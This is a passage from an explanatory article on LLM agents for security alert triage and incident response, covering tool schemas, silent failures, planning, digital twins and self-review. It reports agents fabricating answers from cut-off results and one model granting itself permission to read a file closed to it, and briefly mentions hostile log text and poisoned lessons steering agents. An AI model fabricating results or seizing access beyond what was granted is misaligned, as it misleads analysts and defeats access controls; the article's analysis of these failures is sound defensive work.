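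With searches, the models correctly identified the attack in about 93% of runs on average, up from zero. Eilertsen and colleagues write that without searches the models wrongly called the attack benign, but by their own figures two thirds of those verdicts were "uncertain". In a SOC, an uncertain verdict would normally send the alert to an analyst, so the improvement in triage would be smaller than the increase from zero suggests.

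If we count "uncertain" as an escalation, the searches cut wrongful dismissals of the attack from 34% of runs to just under 2%, and needless escalations from 56% to 44%. But GPT-5-mini, which had a perfect score on the attack, escalated every case with or without the searches, so it would have saved the analysts no reading. It did label the attack "malicious" and the quiet period "uncertain", which could help analysts decide what to read first.

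The test covered only one attack and one quiet period, so it provides very little evidence about other attacks. The 100 runs per model show how consistently a model judges the same case. The investigator also had instructions to consider repeated login failures, with "failure" as a suggested search term, and this attack had left hundreds of failed logins. A program that counted failed logins might have done just as well.

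The version without searches never received the detailed log evidence. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* is therefore wrong to say that the model had the same data both times, which is its reason for attributing the improvement to the structure around the model. The experiment shows that access to the logs helps, but not whether the three separate roles do, because there was no single agent for comparison. The researchers present the system as a proof of concept, and they used small, cheap models, one of them from March 2024.

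### Wrong arguments

A wrong argument does little harm if the tool rejects it, but *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial data services often fail to do so. In one service, a search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned no results and no error. When the company size was "51-200" instead of the expected "51,200", the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter.

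The same thing can happen in a log search. If the logs record failed logins as "failure" and the agent searches for "failed", the empty result looks like evidence that nobody was guessing passwords.

Where the service published its accepted values mattered most. Excluding requests that the services still interpreted correctly, all 111 bad requests produced an error when the schema contained the rule. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed without an error. Agents rarely recovered from these silent failures. Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, 11 had tried another value, and none of those found the data. For one parameter whose description gave a single example, models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 attempts once the schema listed the valid values.

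The researchers work with the company whose gateway they used to reach these services, and the gateway's validator raised nearly all of the errors. This is still consistent with their advice, since a validator can only enforce rules that are in the schema. The list of accepted values has to be complete, though. One car-search tool described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", and all 23 requests for certified pre-owned cars became searches for used ones, although the service had a separate value for certified cars.

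In a trace, a wrong argument may show up as a filter value that appears nowhere in the schema or the logs, or as a count that stays the same when the agent adds a filter. The tool should list every accepted value, reject unknown parameters, and name the valid options in its error message.

Some services will still ignore a filter without warning. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, catch this with simple arithmetic. If N(A) is the number of records that match condition A, then for any second condition B

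N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose an account has 40 logins in an hour, and the agent queries a service for how many came from outside the company. If the service ignores the "outside the company" condition, it returns 40. The software then queries for logins that did not come from outside and gets 40 again. The two counts should add up to 40 but add up to 80, so the software can detect that at least one is wrong without having the correct count.

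In SQL, a log record with no source address matches neither a condition on that address nor its opposite, so the software has to count such records separately. The queries must also cover a period that has ended, or new events will arrive between queries and the counts won't add up.

The response to a failed check matters even more. Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on counting tasks in which the service misread the request without reporting an error.

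| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn the model and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% (0% to 59%, depending on the model) |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

Many of the models mentioned the warning but still reported the bad number. Three newer models from OpenAI did hardly better without the check, and 70.2% of their answers were wrong. So the software that runs the tools should withhold a result it has shown to be wrong.

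Withholding mostly produces abstentions rather than correct answers. With a fault in a quarter of the tasks, the system answered 67% of them and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. A SOC would escalate or retry the others, adding to the analysts' workload. On nine real services, with one filter name deliberately wrong in the documentation, the full system reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Simply rejecting parameters that the service doesn't officially support did equally well.

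### Failed calls and cut-off results

Agents are much better at noticing an error message than a bad result. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time after an explicit error and 58.8% of the time after a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked as intended, so even the 58.8% figure overstates how often they detected the fault. Instructing the agents to check every result made no difference.

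A failed tool call can also look like an empty result. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) notes that agents often accept a response containing only "Service under maintenance" or "No results found" as a correct answer. Of the two, only "No results found" gives a triage agent any evidence that nothing happened.

Agents fabricate answers more often when a tool returns cut-off results than when it refuses or returns nothing, because cut-off results give them real data to build on. Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 16.0% of runs after an explicit refusal, 19.8% after an empty result and 35.2% after a misleading partial one. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

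Supervision by a second, stronger model reduced fabrication after partial results only from 38.3% to 32.1% across the main set of tasks. The partial data contained no error to trigger a review, and the agent's answer was consistent with the rows it had received. An instruction never to fabricate didn't help, because the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

The remedy is for the tool to report how the search went in a status field that code fills in. The following statuses would cover most log searches.

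| Status | When the tool returns it | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The search finished and matched some records | These events are in the log |
| Found nothing | The search finished, the log was complete, and nothing matched | This log contains no such event |
| Incomplete | The search hit a row or time limit, or the log has a gap | The returned events are in the log, but others may be missing |
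| Rejected | An argument was invalid | Nothing, until it corrects the request |
| Did not run | The service was down or refused access | Nothing |

MCP's `isError` flag cannot express all of these statuses, but a server can define the status in its output schema so that applications can check it automatically. Before returning "found nothing", the tool should count all events from the same machine over the same period. If there are none, the machine may have stopped sending logs, so the tool should return "incomplete".

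Row limits are still useful, since a log search can return millions of records. The tool should return the total number of matches along with the first few, and the database should do any counting or summing. In older traces without a status field, a result with exactly as many rows as the limit was probably cut off. Dip and colleagues found that 6 of 14 public research services returned fewer records than requested, with no error, when the request exceeded their page limit.

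When a search does not run, its status should include whether retrying could help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. This is sensible after a timeout, which may be temporary, but wastes time after a refusal, because waiting won't fix it. If a necessary search still hasn't run after any retries, code should block the dismissal and escalate the alert.

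### Missing organizational context

Agents sometimes misread evidence even when every search works, because they don't know the organization. In a sample run from the Oslo study, the agent found 286 failed logins for the user "daryl" from the address 127.0.0.1. It called this a brute-force attack from a single source and listed the address as a sign of compromise. But a computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so the attempts reached the login service from a program on the same server, possibly a web page that passes on passwords from visitors anywhere.

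The "malicious" verdict was correct, but the evidence did not identify the attacker. A response system that blocked 127.0.0.1 could have broken the server's own programs without stopping the intruder. To find the real source, the agent would need to know which programs on that machine log in on behalf of users, and then search their logs.

This failure is hard to spot in a trace because every tool call succeeds. A reviewer can find it by looking for words such as "unusual" or "unauthorized" in the agent's reasoning that no lookup supports.

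A SOC can give the agent tools that look up a machine's purpose, an account's owner and role, and the schedule of approved maintenance. Each result should include the date the record was last updated, because these records go out of date quickly. If there is no entry, the tool should return "unknown", since administrators don't always record their work.

### Too many tools and too much access

Every additional tool takes up space in the model's input and gives it another way to make mistakes. Li and colleagues first gave models a search tool with all 20 parameters, although the task needed only three. In every call, two models filled in a parameter whose value they could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. Cutting the tool down to the three needed parameters solved the problem for all of them.

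Tokal and colleagues apply the same idea to whole tools. Their planning agent passes on only the tools needed for the current stage, so the next agent has less text to read and fewer distractions. They did not test this separately, so its contribution is unclear. In triage, code can choose the tools by type of alert, so that an agent investigating a mail login starts with login records, account details and the mail server's logs. The agent should also be able to request other tools, or it will miss evidence in unusual cases. If an agent has too many tools, its trace may show calls unrelated to the alert, invented parameter values, or repeated switching between similar tools.

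Investigation tools should have read-only access by default. In an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, some tasks involved a file that the agent did not have permission to read. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, the correct answers of one model, DeepSeek-V4, rose from 9.7% to 81.9% on these tasks. This counts as a success in a benchmark about recovering from errors, but in a SOC it would mean that an agent had given itself access to a file that someone had closed to it, and perhaps altered evidence.

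The read-only restriction is most reliable when it is set in the credentials. A database account without write permission cannot run any write command, including those a filter's author didn't think of. The Oslo workflow checked that each free-form query was a single read command and contained no forbidden keywords, which is a reasonable second layer. MCP servers can attach notes about a tool's behavior, but the specification says applications should not trust these notes unless they trust the server.

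An agent with read-only access can still overload a SIEM with resource-intensive searches or read records it doesn't need, so it also needs limits on time, volume and which logs it can open. Hostile text in a search result can still mislead the agent, but read-only access prevents a misled agent from changing anything through that tool.

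## Planning an investigation or a response

An agent with good search tools still has to decide which searches to run, in what order, and when to stop. A poor plan wastes searches or ends the investigation before the agent runs the decisive one. During incident response, the agent also changes the systems involved, so a poor plan can destroy evidence or take down a working service.

### Four ways to plan

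| Strategy | Cost | What it adapts to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Little per case, but people must write and update it | Only the cases its authors foresaw | Misses evidence in other logs |
| Plan first, then execute | One planning call plus the searches | The details of the alert, but not later results | Carries out steps that an earlier result has made pointless |
| Replan after each result | A model call with a growing history at every step | Every result | Drifts, repeats searches or stops early |
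| High-level planner that delegates | Planning calls on top of the calls that do the work | Whatever reaches the planner when it next runs | Loses details in the hand-off or keeps an outdated goal |

Replanning uses many tokens because the model rereads its whole history before each step. If the instructions and the alert take up 1,000 tokens and each of ten searches returns 2,000, an agent that replans after every search reads about 121,000 tokens in total. An agent that plans once, runs all ten searches and reads the results together reads about 22,000. If the agent fixes its plan before opening any logs, hostile text in them also has less influence over its next step.

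Of the 100 papers on security agents that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 80 describe agents that revise their next steps as results arrive. In 22 papers, the agents separate high-level goals from the steps that carry them out, and 18 of those papers also describe replanning. Only four describe returning to an earlier choice after a failure, and 16 give too little detail to classify. The review does not separately count fixed procedures or plans written in advance, although it includes an Nvidia system that turns each vulnerability into a checklist and then works through it.

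Delegation keeps details away from the planner. PentestGPT, an agent for simulated attacks, keeps its strategy in a tree of tasks and has a separate module write the commands, so command output doesn't crowd out the overall goal. The planner and the command writer can be prompts to the same model, so delegation doesn't require extra agents, which cause problems when each step depends on the last.

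For triage, replanning within a budget can follow the fixed searches that every investigation needs.

### A suspicious login

Suppose an alert reports a successful login to an accountant's mailbox at 2:40 a.m., from an address the account has never used. The case and its numbers are illustrative. Before searching, the agent writes down three explanations, with starting probabilities taken from similar past alerts:

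- An attacker has the password: 2%.
- The accountant is working from a new location: 78%.
- A program approved by the company is reading the mailbox on the accountant's behalf: 20%.

The agent then looks for searches whose results would differ between these explanations. The table gives the chance of each result if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

| Search and result | Attacker | Accountant | Approved program |
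|---|---|---|---|
| Device lookup: the login came from a registered device | 5% | 90% | 1% |
| Program lookup: the address belongs to an approved program | 0.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Mailbox history: no suspicious changes after the login | 40% | 99% | 99% |

The agent has a budget of six searches and two minutes. At the earlier costs of $40 for a review and $10,000 for a missed attack, it may dismiss the alert once the probability of an attack is below 0.4%. It escalates if the budget runs out or if no remaining search could bring the probability that low.

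After each search, code multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of getting that result if the explanation is true, then rescales the three products to add up to 100%. If the device lookup finds a registered device, the products are 0.1, 70.2 and 0.2. The probability of an attack falls to 0.14%, and the agent can dismiss the alert after one search.

If the lookup returns nothing, the next step depends on why. If the log is complete, the device is not registered. The probability of an attack then rises to 6.4%, and the approved program becomes the most likely explanation, at 67%. The agent should therefore check the list of approved programs next, even if it had planned to check the accountant's travel calendar.

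If the login service recorded no device information that night, the probabilities do not change, and the agent needs another source to answer the same question, such as the record of the confirmation code sent to the accountant's phone.

Suppose the log is complete and the agent looks up the address. A match with an approved program lowers the probability of an attack to 0.05%, so the agent dismisses the alert. Without a match, the probability rises to about 18%. Even a clean mailbox search would only lower it to 8%, which is still high enough to escalate, so the agent should escalate immediately. It can still run the search to save the analyst some time.

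The agent can use the same numbers to set the budget. Without the program lookup, it would have to escalate, at a cost of $40. The lookup has a 64% chance of finding a match, which would replace that cost with an expected loss of about $5 from a possible missed attack. The lookup is therefore worth up to about $22, far more than a log search normally costs.

The agent should replan when a result is unlikely under every explanation. For example, the login may have come from the accountant's laptop while office records show the same laptop in use at a desk. Updating the three probabilities would only shift probability among explanations that don't fit the evidence. The agent should add a new explanation, such as an attacker who copied the laptop's login session, and choose its searches again.

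Few SOCs have good data for these percentages, and the calculation also assumes that the searches provide independent evidence. With rough estimates, code can enforce a simpler rule that allows a dismissal only after the necessary searches have run and a record supports a specific harmless explanation.

### Plans that change the system

Response actions, unlike most log searches, can cause harm if they run in the wrong order. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) gives the example of a server infected with ransomware. The reference plan disconnects the server, checks other machines for the same traffic, copies the disk, wipes it, installs a newer operating system and restores the data from a backup. If the agent wipes the disk before copying it, the evidence is permanently lost.

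Timing involves a trade-off too. Li and Zhu point out that isolating a machine at once reduces the risk but may alert the intruder that they have been detected. Leaving the intruder limited access in a controlled environment can show what they are after, but it gives them more time.

Companies already automate some responses with playbooks, fixed procedures that isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular alert fires. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its response policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator). Playbooks are predictable, but Hammar and colleagues note that experts have to keep them up to date and that the instructions in them are often too vague to execute directly.

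### Looking ahead with the model's own predictions

Hammar and colleagues track a recovery with six yes-or-no entries: whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weakness and restored service. All six start at 0, and the recovery is complete when all are 1. At each step, the system does the following:

1. A language model proposes three actions.
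2. For each action, the same model predicts the new state, proposes another action and continues until it predicts that all six entries are 1. It does this three times.
3. Code picks the action with the shortest average recovery.

The researchers further trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 incidents with their responses, then tested it on 25 incidents from public datasets and five false alarms. The recovery score below is the number of actions taken, counting any action that includes unnecessary steps twice.

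| System | Recovery score (lower is better) | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without lookahead | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without the extra training | 25.68 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

Lookahead greatly improved the small model, which did worse than all three general models when it ran without lookahead. The researchers did not add lookahead to the general models, so the results don't show whether stronger models would benefit as much.

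The lookahead also brings in no outside information, because the model that proposes an action also predicts its effect. Hammar and colleagues prove that their method avoids useless actions if at least one candidate is useful, the number of simulations is large enough and

δ > 2ηJ(J′ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest number of steps that a useful action saves, J is the longest expected recovery from any state, and J′ is the model's estimate of J. The error η is the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. If J and J′ are both 10 and every useful action saves at least one step, η must be below 1/220, or about 0.5%. Few models will predict the effects of security actions that accurately, so the theorem provides little assurance in practice. The researchers recommend that a person validate most actions before they run.

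*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a system in which a model predicts the type and priority of the next alerts. If the real alerts differ, the system stops the plan, revises its guess about the attacker's methods and plans again. The researchers report recoveries up to 23% faster than those of leading general models. A SOC using this rule would need to rule out a failed sensor before replanning.

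### Testing actions in a digital twin

A digital twin is an isolated copy of the affected machines, services and settings, where a defender can test a command before running it on the real network. A simulator is faster but more abstract. It might represent the network as a graph, with a probability that the attack spreads along each link, without running any real software.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) combines lookahead with a digital twin. The system uses simulation to choose which machine to recover first, for example one that connects two compromised parts of the network, and tests the commands in the twin. On a network of five servers, it recovered in about 90% of runs, while general models such as GPT-5.5 stayed below 75% even with the same recovery order. Two earlier language-model methods, one of which used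 lookahead without the twin, reached 50% to 65%. This is some evidence that the twin contributes more than lookahead alone.

Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, extended the approach to a network of about 33 components:

1. A model infers the attack from the alerts. The twin replays this attack, and the model gets one chance to correct its account if the effects don't match.
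2. A planner chooses the next machine to recover.
3. A model proposes two recovery actions and possible continuations, and another model turns them into commands, including commands that verify the result.
4. Software checks that the files, services and network paths in the commands exist, then runs the commands in the twin. Every candidate starts from the same saved state.
5. Software rejects a candidate if any command in its continuations fails, and picks the fastest of the rest. If every candidate fails, no action goes ahead.

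The table compares the system with the most successful general model in each scenario.

| Scenario | Success with twin | Success of best general model | Planning time with twin | Planning time of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attacker | 90% | 72% (GPT-5.5) | 80 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Experienced attacker | 88% | 67% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 103 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Expert attacker | 86% | 60% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 107 minutes | 80 minutes |

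The system also executed its plans faster, but in the novice scenario it saved only 23 seconds of execution and spent 51 more minutes planning. Because ransomware can spread in minutes, a SOC would have to contain the attack first with a quick, reversible action and use the twin to plan the slower recovery.

These results probably overstate how well the system would do on a real network. The trials took place in the twin itself, so the twin matched the system under repair perfectly. A twin of a real network may lack a recent configuration change or an unusual program that depends on the server. The plans are also based on clean machines staying clean during the recovery, but a live intruder could attack them again. And the system had specially trained models as well as the twin, so the comparison doesn't show how much the twin added.

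The model can also infer the attack incorrectly. In the novice scenario, it identified on average 50% of the attacker's actions before the replay and 60% after it. The five-server study describes this as a weakness because a wrong account of the attack makes the choice of which machine to recover first less reliable.

### Language models in simulated networks

CAGE Challenge 4 is a public competition in which five agents defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. The team loses points when users can't work or the attacker disrupts a service. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini ran all five agents. This team averaged −2,547 points, compared with −493 for a team trained with reinforcement learning, and took 104 times as long to run. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the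 GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than no defense.

The comparison favored the trained team because the language model wasn't told about the scoring. The model also saw only the current observation and the result of its last action, so it couldn't follow a plan over many steps. Each setting had only two runs of 500 steps.

Rice and colleagues found that the simulator discards any action sent to an agent that is still busy, without reporting an error. Castro and colleagues had left the "sleep" action out of the prompt to keep the agents active, so some of the model's actions probably never ran. Small differences in CAGE scores also mean little. Rice and colleagues found that two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points, more than the 4.65 points that separated the top two entries on the leaderboard. Such noise cannot explain the gap of about 2,000 points in Castro and colleagues'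 test.

In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) got much better results in another simulator, Cyberwheel. Every five steps, a planner chose a section of the network to defend. At each step, an executor placed a decoy there, isolated a machine or did nothing. Replacing only the trained planner with a language model helped little as the network grew. With Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, the attacker spread in only about 1% of steps and caused almost no disruption on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. The researchers had to retrain the reinforcement-learning defender for each network size.

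This suggests that choosing the exact action is harder than choosing where to act, at least in this simulator. Smaller models performed worse. The two studies are hard to compare because Cyberwheel had fewer actions and gave the model a summary of past alerts and an estimate of the attack's stage. Both used a scripted attacker. The figures for spread and disruption don't show how many healthy machines the defender isolated, although the scoring penalized isolating them.

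### How plans fail

An agent may stop too early, either by settling on the first plausible explanation or by declaring a recovery complete because it has issued the last command. In the logs of an investigation, the sign is a final answer given with budget left and a required search not run. In a response, the sign is a stage marked complete with no later check, such as "attacker removed" without a search for the attacker's processes. Code can keep the run from ending until the required searches and checks have finished.

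An agent can ignore new evidence and keep following its plan. The log then shows a result that contradicts the plan, followed by the next planned step. This can happen when a long history causes the model to lose track of earlier findings, or when a planner sets a goal for five steps and can't react in between. Recording the expected result before each action makes the problem easy to detect automatically. Plans can also expire. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model advises a trained defender in two earlier CAGE challenges, and once its advice about a machine is stale, software replaces that advice with weak defaults.

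Agents can repeat actions that have already failed. When Castro and colleagues grouped the reasons o3-mini gave for 499 actions in one run, 93 fell into a group about failed attempts to place decoys or analyze machines. The usual sign of this repetition is the same call with the same arguments and the same error. Code can block another attempt until something relevant has changed. If the system discards actions without returning an error, as the CAGE simulator does, the log should record both what the agent requested and what ran.

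A plan may rest on invented preconditions, such as a backup that doesn't exist or a permission the agent doesn't have. Models can also misinterpret the available actions. Before Castro and colleagues defined "remove" in their prompt, the model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine, when it meant deleting malicious processes. One sign of an invented precondition in the log is a plan that mentions a machine, file or fact found in no earlier result. The plan should list what each step depends on, and code should check those things before the first irreversible action. For example, it should confirm that a backup exists and predates the infection before anyone wipes an infected server's disk.

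## Having the system review its own decisions

After an agent finishes searching and drafts a decision, the workflow can review the draft before acting on it. A review can catch misread evidence. In the mail-server case, the records already pointed to harmless activity, and two more agents corrected the first agent's decision to escalate. But rereading can't find records that the searches missed, and a review can also change a correct decision to a wrong one.

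In same-context review, the model reviews its answer with its earlier reasoning still in view. This design takes the least extra computation, only another prompt or two, and most of the early work on reflection used it.

### Three methods

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model with three prompts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The model reads the task and the draft and writes feedback, which should point to a specific passage and propose a specific change.
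3. The model writes a new draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in view.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the process reaches a limit, which was four rounds in their tests.

For the accountant's login at 2:40 a.m., the feedback might be that the draft calls the login harmless without explaining the new address.

Across seven tasks, Self-Refine raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. Several of these tasks, such as writing a dialogue reply, have no single right answer, so people or GPT-4 judged which version was better. On math problems the gain was at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong. A decision to dismiss or escalate is more like a math answer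 than a dialogue reply.

Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues introduced in *Reflexion* (2023), spreads the review over several attempts at the same task:

1. An actor attempts the task, for example as a ReAct agent with tools.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a set of tests, a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule or another model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads it along with the score and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
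4. Software saves the explanation in a memory that holds the last one to three of them, and the actor tries again with the memory in its input.

The method depends heavily on the evaluator. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion, which ran tests the model had written. Without the tests, reflection lowered the score to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. With the tests but no written explanations, the score stayed at 60%. The gain and the loss are only four programs each, so these results are suggestive at best.

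A SOC has no such evaluator for a live alert. It could instead save lessons from cases that analysts later corrected, although an attacker who got text into those lessons could influence future decisions.

The third method, Chain-of-Verification, checks a draft claim by claim. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a draft, list questions that would test the draft's claims, answer the questions, and revise the draft to fit the answers. The variants differ in what text the model is given when it answers. The table shows their scores when Llama 65B, an open model, wrote short biographies. The score is the percentage of stated facts that an automatic fact-checker could support.

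| Variant | Score | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question in its own prompt, without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a step that compares each answer with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped because models tend to repeat mistakes in their input. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which models tended to answer "yes" whether or not the claim was true. A triage system should therefore ask "Which device did this login come from?" rather than "Did this login come from a registered device?"

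Part of the improvement came from leaving out information. The revised biographies were shorter, and in a test with lists of names, revision removed some correct names along with many wrong ones. A triage system can't improve its score by leaving out doubtful answers, because it has to either dismiss or escalate each alert.

### Early doubts

In early 2024, Andrew Ng recommended reflection in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection* as a quick change that could bring surprising gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues had already questioned the evidence for it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They found that some of the best-known results came from software that compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Without this check, accuracy fell.

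| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

They also found that a weak first prompt can make a review look useful. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a sentence containing a long list of concepts, and Madaan and colleagues had reported that review raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and the review lowered the score to 75.1%. A review could look useful in triage for the same reason if only the review prompt explains that a missed attack does far more harm than a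 needless escalation.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable feedback from outside the model, or after large-scale training in self-correction. The researchers consider a comparison unfair if only the review gets a search engine that the first attempt could also have used. A triage review that gets extra log searches needs the same scrutiny, because the first pass might have done just as well with them.

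### When review raises accuracy

Suppose a share p of the decisions are correct before review. The review repairs a share c of the wrong decisions and breaks a share b of the correct ones. Afterwards, the share of correct decisions is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c.

The change is p′ − p = (1 − p)c − pb, so accuracy rises only if

c / b > p / (1 − p).

A system that is 90% accurate makes nine correct decisions for every wrong one. Having it review those decisions therefore raises accuracy only if the share of wrong decisions it repairs is more than nine times the share of correct decisions it breaks. Reitich (2026) derives this condition in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that it tightens quickly as accuracy rises. The ratio must exceed 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a review that breaks more than about 5% of the correct decisions lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong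 one.

The same kind of review step can therefore help one system and harm another. Reitich had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. Mistral, the weaker model, improved from 34.6% to 85.2%, correcting 263 wrong answers and changing 10 right answers to wrong ones. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, correcting 32 wrong answers but changing 114 right answers to wrong ones.

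If every round of review repairs the same fraction c of errors and breaks the same fraction b of correct answers, accuracy moves towards c / (b + c), whatever the starting point. For a review that repairs 20% of errors and breaks 5% of correct answers, that limit is 80%. Repeating this review would improve a system that is right 70% of the time and gradually degrade one that is right 90% of the time. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) covers the case where outside feedback prevents the review from breaking any correct answers (b = 0), so accuracy approaches 100%.

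In practice the rates change between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models got worse over successive rounds at recognizing the correct answers that remained under review, although their reviews still corrected more answers than they made wrong.

A team can't calculate c and b from overall accuracy before and after the review. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 went from 191 correct math answers out of 200 to 183 after review. It broke eight more answers than it repaired, but as Reitich notes, it could have repaired none of its nine wrong answers or all of them. To calculate c and b, the team has to log each decision before and after the review.

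### What newer models can do

Models have become better at correcting themselves since 2023. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found consistent improvement in models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, though each additional round of correction helped less. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models without outside feedback and found that review improved the average result across models on every benchmark.

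The largest gains came on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check by substituting the answer into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these without making any correct answers wrong. Triage decisions can't be checked this easily, because the missing fact may not be in the model's input.

Some of the other gains depended on low starting scores. On a set of expert-level exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 16.5% to 23.5% even though its review made about half of its correct answers wrong. It had started with five times as many wrong answers as correct ones, so fixing a modest share of them was enough to raise the score. If it had started at 90%, the same rates of fixing and spoiling answers would have lowered its score to about 45%. The rates would surely differ on easier questions, but the example shows why these gains may not carry over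 to a system that is already mostly right.

Stronger models may also leave errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and an earlier Claude model corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the more accurate DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors, but this needs testing on many more models. If the explanation is right, c tends to fall as the required ratio rises.

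### Five approaches on 1,247 alerts

The best evidence on review in triage comes from an October 2026 study by Tsegai and colleagues, which compared five common approaches on ALERT-BENCH. Each approach investigated the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, through a live SIEM. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and had the same tools: four kinds of search and a lookup of machine names.

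The approaches were:

- Direct-Prompt: the model makes a few searches and decides in a single pass.
- ReAct: the model reads each result before choosing the next search.
- Self-Consistency: three separate ReAct runs vote on the decision.
- Self-Refine: the model investigates, then criticizes and revises its decision.
- Chain-of-Verification: the model investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising.

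| Approach | Search limit | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 3 | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 5 | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 15 | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 10 | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |

The paper states only some of these figures. The others follow from its F1 scores, investigation loads and totals.

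The simplest approach had the best F1, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and did worst. Even the best result would be unacceptable in a SOC, because four in ten attack alerts went unexamined by analysts.

A single ReAct run caught slightly less than half of the attacks, which helps explain the result for Self-Consistency, because a majority vote tends to make things worse when each run is more likely to be wrong than right. Since a missed attack does much more harm than an unnecessary escalation, it might make more sense to escalate whenever any of the three runs does.

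### Where the investigations went wrong

The logs of the 6,235 investigations show three recurring problems.

The agents treated empty searches as evidence that nothing had happened. When no search returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts whether or not they found records, and retrieving records changed that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

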